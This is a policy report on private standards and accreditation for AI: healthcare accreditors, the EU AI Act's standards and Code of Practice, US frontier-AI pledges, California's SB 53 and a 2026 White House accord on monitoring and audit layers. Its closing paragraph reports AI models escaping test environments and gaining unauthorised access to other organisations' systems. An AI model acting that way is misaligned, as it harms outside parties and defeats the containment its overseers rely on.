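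URAC accredits both organisations that use AI and those that develop it. Users have to explain how they will test a tool in their own setting, check that it suits their patients and train staff. Developers have to show how they trained and tested their models, how they deal with drift (a decline in accuracy as conditions change) and what they tell customers about a tool's limitations. An independent board reviews each application without knowing the applicant's name, which should help keep a large customer's reputation from influencing the result. URAC looks at how an organisation manages AI but does not inspect the tools' code.

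The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an industry group, published a standard for predictive health AI in the same month. It covers data verification, explainability, quality control, recalibration and testing before full use, and contains both recommendations ("should") and requirements ("shall"). It excludes generative AI and ambient scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the doctor's notes. Developers declare their own compliance. The CTA issues no badge and carries out no reviews, so it does not know how many have adopted the standard. When the industry complained that an earlier CTA standard, for step counters, was too easy to meet, the CTA quickly tightened it.

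| Programme | What it covers | Who checks | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | How healthcare organisations use AI | Joint Commission | One health system announced, July 2026 |
| URAC accreditation | How organisations use or develop AI | URAC | Eight organisations by September 2026 |
| CTA standard | Predictive health AI products | The developer | Unknown |

About ten organisations had signed contracts with URAC by December 2025, and the first three earned accreditation in August 2026. Eight were accredited by September 4, and URAC called the programme one of the fastest-adopted in its history. They work in areas such as pharmacy, online mental health care and independent medical review, and URAC does not describe any of them as a hospital.

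### Routes to obligation

The Joint Commission could make its AI standards binding most directly by moving them into the manual it uses to accredit hospitals. So far it has kept its AI certification separate, and its 2026 manual has fewer requirements. The Joint Commission (2025) cut 48 percent of those tied to Medicare's conditions and moved most of those that go beyond Medicare into a new set of National Performance Goals, where an AI requirement would probably belong. CMS's 2026 rule would still allow such a requirement, but competition for hospitals discourages accreditors from adding any.

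Medicare could also adopt AI standards itself. In December 2025 the health department (HHS) asked the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care (Federal Register, 2025). One of its ten questions was how HHS could best support private accreditation and certification. HHS received 7,330 comments, but no Condition of Participation on AI seems to have followed.

Patients' lawyers can use the guidance without the government's permission. Since *Darling*, juries in Illinois have been able to consider accreditation standards when deciding whether a hospital was negligent. In *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues call the guidance non-binding but suggest that hospitals and developers consider tracking the industry consensus. A hospital could argue that it never accepted the guidance, whereas Charleston Community Memorial, the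 hospital in *Darling*, had chosen to be accredited. That argument would be harder to make for a hospital with the certificate. The AI policies that hospitals write to follow the guidance may put them at greater legal risk, since the *Darling* jury could also consider the hospital's own bylaws. It is unclear whether any patient has yet used either kind of document in a case about AI.

Insurers could demand certification too. A malpractice insurer might charge uncertified hospitals more, and a health insurer might leave them out of its network. It is also unclear whether any insurer has done so, but URAC has been seeking support from the legislators who write insurance law. In April, Griffin told the National Council of Insurance Legislators in *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (2026) that without national guardrails, payers could not tell safe AI products from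 unsafe ones.

States have shown the most interest. Griffin counted 38 that enacted some kind of AI measure in 2025, and said in December that more than 20 had approached URAC. Some asked whether they could write laws promoting accreditation or use it in their own departments. It is uncertain whether any of these enquiries has led to a law. The Affordable Care Act is a precedent, since it requires health plans sold on its exchanges to be accredited by a recognised body.

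Griffin called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Organisations are unlikely to seek accreditation until regulators require it, and regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it. Congress avoided the problem in 1965 because most hospitals were already accredited. The Pentagon, by contrast, planned to require cybersecurity assessments that most contractors had not yet undergone.

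### A middle course and its critics

Griffin says that state and federal officials see accreditation as "a nice sort of middle ground" that avoids stifling regulation. URAC benefits from this view because it sells accreditation, but the argument has some merit. Accreditors can revise a standard much faster than a federal agency, and they can visit organisations that the government has no staff to inspect.

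Other officials distrust the people writing the standards. Deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill said of CHAI, "They don't speak for us", and described it as a potential cartel that start-ups might feel they had to join to compete. In October 2025 his superior, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned against letting CHAI build a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. The venture capital firm a16z argued that large incumbents such as Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic dominated CHAI's leadership, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

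A16z invests in start-ups, and Kennedy and O'Neill wanted fewer federal barriers to AI, so none of them was asking for stricter inspection. Their concern is still reasonable, because the associations behind the Joint Commission once had similar influence over Medicare's requirements. Kennedy's department has also asked how to support private accreditation, so its leaders evidently object to CHAI more than to accreditation itself.

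Cost is likely to matter most to small hospitals. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission bases its fee on an organisation's type and size, and that its leaders say the programme suits small rural clinics as well as large systems. Griffin says URAC would not expect a community clinic to have the same procedures as a large teaching hospital. But the fee may be a smaller expense than the preparation. Hackensack Meridian had been running its AI governance framework for four years before it passed its three-week review.

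There is little evidence that any of this protects patients. The guidance gives a reason for every element but cites no study showing that the practice reduces harm. A hospital could have an AI committee, a dashboard and well-trained staff and still use a tool that misses too many cases. Researchers could compare errors in certified and uncertified hospitals, but the first hospitals to apply are probably those that already manage AI well, so they would likely do better even without a certificate.

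## The EU AI Act: standards and codes that count as compliance

American accreditors wrote their hospital AI standards without knowing whether any law would refer to them. The European Union wrote the law first. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, provided for private standards to have legal effect, though nobody had finished writing them. The Act also provided for a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

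### From essential requirements to a cited standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to private standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

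1. Legislators state the requirement in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards that say how to meet it.
3. A joint committee of experts, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
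5. From then on, the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. The European Commission cites a particular edition, so CEN and CENELEC, unlike the Joint Commission under the original Medicare law, cannot change the legal position by revising their text. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the European Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

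### Notified bodies and self-assessment

A notified body is an outside assessor, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to check products before they go on sale. The AI Act requires these checks less often than people tend to think.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as face recognition, built to cited standards | The company itself or a notified body, as the company chooses |
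| Biometric system not fully built to such standards | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or critical infrastructure | The company itself |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A public authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for police or immigration authorities. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also follows AI standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets out this condition.

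Following a private standard can therefore spare a European company an outside inspection, whereas the Joint Commission sent surveyors to inspect the American hospitals that adopted its standards. The European arrangement is cheaper, but for most of the listed uses no independent body checks the system before it goes on sale. National authorities can check it afterwards, as they do with other products.

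The Omnibus also introduced a list of codes for types of product, biometric system and underlying AI technology, so that an authority can approve a notified body only for the kinds of AI it understands. But companies generally choose their notified body, so these bodies have the same reason to be lenient as hospital accreditors.

Capacity may also be a problem. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can assess the AI in them for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Authorities will then have about six months to process applications filed close to the deadline before the AI rules for products take effect.

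### Two rulings on private standards

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice settled how far a cited standard becomes law. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre because the crushed rock under the building contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued its supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the European judges whether they could interpret the harmonised standard for the rock.

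The judges ruled that they could interpret the standard. A private body had written it and nobody had to follow it, but it formed part of EU law because the Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published its reference. They also ruled that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was of good enough quality under the sales contract. The Illinois judges in *Darling* had given accreditation standards similarly limited weight.

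The ruling made the Commission responsible for supervising standards closely. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission stressed that the standards bodies were responsible for technical content. It later told the Ombudsman that it fully accepted its duty of "detailed monitoring". Seven officials now follow JTC 21 as observers, but they do not draft or vote.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that decision in March 2024, finding an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported. People must be able to read the law that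 applies to them, even if a private body wrote it and sells copies.

The judges also observed that a company may find it difficult or even impossible to prove compliance by a method other than following the standard, such as an individual expert report, because of the expense and administrative burden. By the test used throughout this report, such a standard is binding in practice.

### One cited standard in October 2026

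The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, puts the next deadline at August 2025, while a Council of the EU presentation puts it at August 2026. Most of the standards were not ready by either date.

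Part of the delay came from the way JTC 21 works. Its members have to reach consensus, and Adam Leon Smith, in a newsletter on AI standards, described it as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The members also had to standardise things for which there was no established good practice, whereas the surgeons who wrote the Minimum Standard in 1919 knew what a complete patient record looked like.

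The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard for which OpenAI and Anthropic hold certificates, according to CEPA, and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules because it rests on a different idea of risk. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft European standards and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

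In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They told the committee to have a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The first one, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The Commission's decision citing it took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It was still the only cited standard when the Parliament's researchers updated their briefing a week later. EN 18286 tells a company how to organise its governance, documentation and control of a system over its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its reach in claiming that "This standard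 changes everything". The standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were still to come, so a company could not yet get a presumption that its product was safe, only that it managed its work properly.

### Moving the dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, postponed them.

- Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, now have until December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months.
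- AI in regulated products has until August 2, 2028, a delay of a year.

Legislators gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with member states' delays in appointing authorities and setting up the system of outside assessment. The Pentagon postponed its cybersecurity inspections two weeks before the Omnibus took effect, partly because it lacked assessors. The EU and the US government had each made a legal deadline depend on private organisations they could not order to work faster.

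The Commission originally proposed that the rules apply once it judged the standards and other support ready, and by the new dates at the latest. The final law's fixed dates are better, because companies with experts on the committee could otherwise have gained extra time by working slowly. But legislators have already moved the deadline once and could do so again. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

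The postponement also extends a grace period. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early. The benefit will depend on how strictly the authorities treat software updates.

The Act lets the Commission bypass the standards bodies by writing its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. By early October it had also proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on European standardisation, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

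### Technical questions and questions of rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being written. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that a committee whose members the public cannot identify should not write rules affecting fundamental rights. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the names of consultants' clients.

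The Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each member, and under the code of conduct participants must not reveal who said what. A questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 suggested that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. That weakens the claim that industry has a majority, but a head count doesn't show who drafts the standards, and an "independent expert" may be a consultant with industry clients.

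Groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses take part with EU funding. The consumer group receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000, for work on all standards, not only AI. Some have real influence. The small business group, for example, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286.

In a letter of May 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court of Justice had required disclosure of finished standards but had not decided whether the public could see agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission holds that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies commercially. The case record, published with the European Commission's reply (2026), shows that in November the Ombudsman found no maladministration. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development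 of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman nevertheless asked for more openness.

The best argument for using private committees is that legislators do not know how to write these standards. The Commission says that turning legal requirements into specifications takes a high level of technical expertise and industry experience. Mueller and Yoo admit that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's, but point out that those best placed to speak for society tend to lack technical knowledge. They think it unfair to compare private standards with an ideal process that does not exist.

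This is convincing for questions such as how to measure a system's error rate, but less so for deciding which errors are acceptable. Suppose a recruitment tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in one group and 20 in the other are qualified. A tool that picks exactly the qualified people selects 50 and 20. To select 35 from each group, it would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first and accept 15 unqualified people from the second. An engineer can calculate both results but has no special authority to choose between them. Discrimination law rules out some choices, and a committee can avoid making the others by telling companies to measure and document the difference, which leaves the decision to the company.

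Mueller and Yoo also argue that private standards bodies can act faster than governments, but the first cited standard under the AI Act, on quality management, took 41 months from the Commission's request. The Act itself took 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the final law. For the first year, though, the committee had to work from a law that was still changing.

### The Code of Practice

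The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

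As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these duties. It points companies instead to the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented. The final version, published on July 10, 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code took less than a year to write, and the public knew who was in charge. On both counts, the process compares well with JTC 21's.

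When the Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Meta signed none of them, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a safety framework and assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early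 for a suitable evaluator and could not find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test a frontier model for such dangers, but it gives developers a reason not to search hard for one that can. No authority designates these evaluators, as one does for notified bodies, and the developer decides whom to hire. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and if it did so regularly, these evaluations could serve the same purpose as a validation survey.

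### What signing is worth

| | Cited harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Committee of the standards bodies | Independent experts, with public comment |
| What the Commission does | Cites it in the Official Journal | Publishes an assessment of its adequacy |
| What following it earns | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |

The Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory can still rely on the Code to show it meets its duties. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and that it may take those commitments into account when setting a fine.

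A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. Meta, which did not sign, may therefore still have to explain how its measures differ from the Code's. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright.

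On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, had enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on its September 2026 agenda. It is unclear whether the Commission has opened a formal case against any frontier company, so the value of signing the code remains untested.

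Signing the Code is voluntary. By not signing, Meta gave up a simpler relationship with the regulator but kept its access to the European market. Calling most of the Code's contents voluntary is misleading, because they describe duties that developers have anyway. The main exception is outside evaluation. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them but does not clearly require outside testers, so a company that has not signed can argue that its own tests are enough.

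The Omnibus also eliminated one way the Code could have become more binding. The original Act let the Commission approve the Code through a formal legal act giving it "general validity" across the EU, though it was never clear what that would have meant for companies that had not signed. Legislators removed this power in July 2026, reasoning that a document with so little legal effect did not need such approval. To make the Code's commitments on outside evaluation very hard for non-signers to refuse, the Commission would now probably have to request a harmonised standard and wait for the committee to write it.

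## Frontier AI companies: from pledges to state law and the 2026 White House accord

The EU imposed legal duties on frontier AI companies and then had experts write a code explaining how to meet them. In the United States, voluntary pledges came first. Companies made them at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. California turned part of the Seoul pledge into a legal duty in 2025, and six companies made new promises to President Trump in September 2026. Congress has passed no comparable law.

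### The 2023 White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments in full.

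1. Red-team new models, which means trying deliberately to make them do harm, with help from independent experts.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities, and set up or join a forum that develops common standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.
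6. Publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outsiders could easily notice a missing report on a new model, but it is hard to imagine how a company could break the eighth promise. The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model that matched GPT-4 without testing it under the pledge. Some of the promises involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

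In the second commitment, the companies promised to develop and adopt shared standards, and the White House text gave the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, as an example. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) highlighted the promise to work with standards bodies. Within a week of making the commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

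The White House called these commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", whereas the surgeons who wrote the Minimum Standard had no law in mind. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Since no such federal regulation is in force, the commitments should still apply on their own terms. They lost their political sponsor in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and eliminated what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

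### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes tests that would show whether a model has it. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

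In Seoul, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise a framework of this kind. The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025. Their promises, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were much more specific than those of 2023.

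Each company had to assess its models' risks before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions, explain how it chose them and give examples. It also had to describe what it would do if a model crossed a threshold. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model if no safeguards could bring the risk below the threshold. The companies agreed to publish all this before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

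The Seoul commitments specified what a company's framework had to cover but let the company choose how much risk to accept, so two companies could set very different thresholds and both comply. The thresholds were supposed to be clear enough for someone to check whether a model had crossed them. But the signers promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks, so a company that consulted nobody could keep this promise by saying so.

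The signers could also change their approach later if they published their reasons. That was sensible given how little anyone knew about measuring these risks, but it let a company weaken its framework without breaking its Seoul promise.

### What California made enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have gross annual revenues above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

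These companies must write, implement and publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes these risks as outcomes that could kill more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

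According to the bill's digest, reproduced by CalMatters, the framework must cover how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 names no particular standard or edition, so it avoids the trouble OSHA had with obsolete texts. The digest suggests that a company only has to describe what it does about standards, and it could presumably explain why it follows some and not others. Brookings reads the provision as stricter, requiring frameworks to show alignment with such standards. Even under the weaker reading, the provision gives private standards a route into the law, because a company that ignores a practice the industry has agreed on will have to account for that in a public document.

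A company can face a civil penalty if it does not publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, or "fails to comply with its own AI framework", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment, but California's attorney general can now sue it.

California avoided the consent problem in the OSHA cases by passing SB 53, an ordinary statute that does not depend on the companies' agreement. But the companies still write the frameworks that bind them, and the law gives them some reason to write vaguely. A promise to delay a release until a specific test shows that a safeguard works is easier to break and to prosecute than a promise to consider appropriate safeguards. Companies must follow their current framework, but they can revise it to require less, provided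 they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is at least €15 million. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but a company with billions in revenue could easily pay the fine.

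### The audits that California dropped

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to a July 2025 analysis, the bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether each company was following its own safety protocol (California Assembly, 2025). The delay was meant to give the auditing industry, then very small, time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed (ZwillGen, 2025). SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had also required annual audits. Its fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

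Legislators softened SB 53 in several other ways, listed in a later analysis by the California Assembly. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made in good faith if they were reasonable at the time. They narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. They removed whistleblower protections for contractors but kept them for employees.

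Without audits, the attorney general depends on others to learn that a company has broken its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a serious weakness, although it was also employees who exposed the problems at Maryland General and eClinicalWorks. Employees of frontier AI companies now have legal protection that the laboratory workers at Maryland General lacked.

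The opposing view is that a law with modest demands is the right start. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), argues that policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, since companies must disclose the safety practices they design and the state can check what they say. The report does not present the law as sufficient, although two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. This is fairly close to ARI's complaint, and the two differ mainly on whether a law without audits should be a model for the rest of the country.

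Ziosi reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Companies that fail to submit required reports or make false statements face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The corresponding Illinois bill is SB 315.

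Congress could override all of these state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly set of state rules. A legislative proposal from the White House (2026) would pre-empt state AI laws, but Congress has not enacted it.

### Looser frameworks and missed promises

While California was making the frameworks enforceable, some companies were relaxing them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, choosing to address it through its product usage rules instead.

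Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its unconditional promise to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version of its policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

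This argument has some merit, since a company that stops by itself may lose customers and influence without reducing the danger much. But the companies knew they had competitors when they made their promises, and the same reasoning could justify dropping almost any safeguard that puts a company at a disadvantage. It also supports a rule that binds every company, since a developer willing to stop could then do so without falling behind. The Seoul commitments did not provide such a rule, because each signer set its own thresholds and could change them. Both revisions probably complied with the Seoul text, since the companies published their reasons.

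Governments have also had trouble getting companies to keep specific promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites Politico's reporting that three of the four had not provided this access by late April 2024. The British government told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

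### Testing before release

The Trump administration initially wanted the government to leave AI alone. It began to change its mind in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from the public. By May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

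The administration drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 90 days before a wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump called off the signing on May 21, saying he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI. The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

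Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the government develops secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). The departments involved include Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce. Companies may decline to take part.

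By early August the administration had reportedly finished the framework for this voluntary programme but would not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. On September 9 a group of organisations asked the president to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, as the eClinicalWorks case showed, but if the programme's rules are secret too, outsiders cannot tell what a company has agreed to or whether the government treats all companies alike.

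The programme may also be less voluntary than it seems. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to remove them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this step unprecedented. Anthropic released newer versions of both in November, but its competitors had seen the government take a model off the market at short notice, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate with testers they could legally refuse. If officials came to treat cooperation as a reason not to use export controls, the testing would become mandatory in practice without any change to the order.

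### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, exactly a year after Newsom approved SB 53, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. Londono (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, did not.

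Companies that train and deploy frontier models committed to four layers of checks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
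2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The arrangement resembles how public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee. Financial auditors, however, compare the accounts with published accounting rules that apply to every company. An auditor under the accord judges whether a company's own controls are working, much as an accountant does in a SOC 2 examination. A company with modest controls could therefore do better in such an audit than one with ambitious controls.

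The clause on hacking responded to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before one of its models was involved in a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This makes the second and fourth layers more important, because controls and warnings are of little use unless somebody with authority acts on them.

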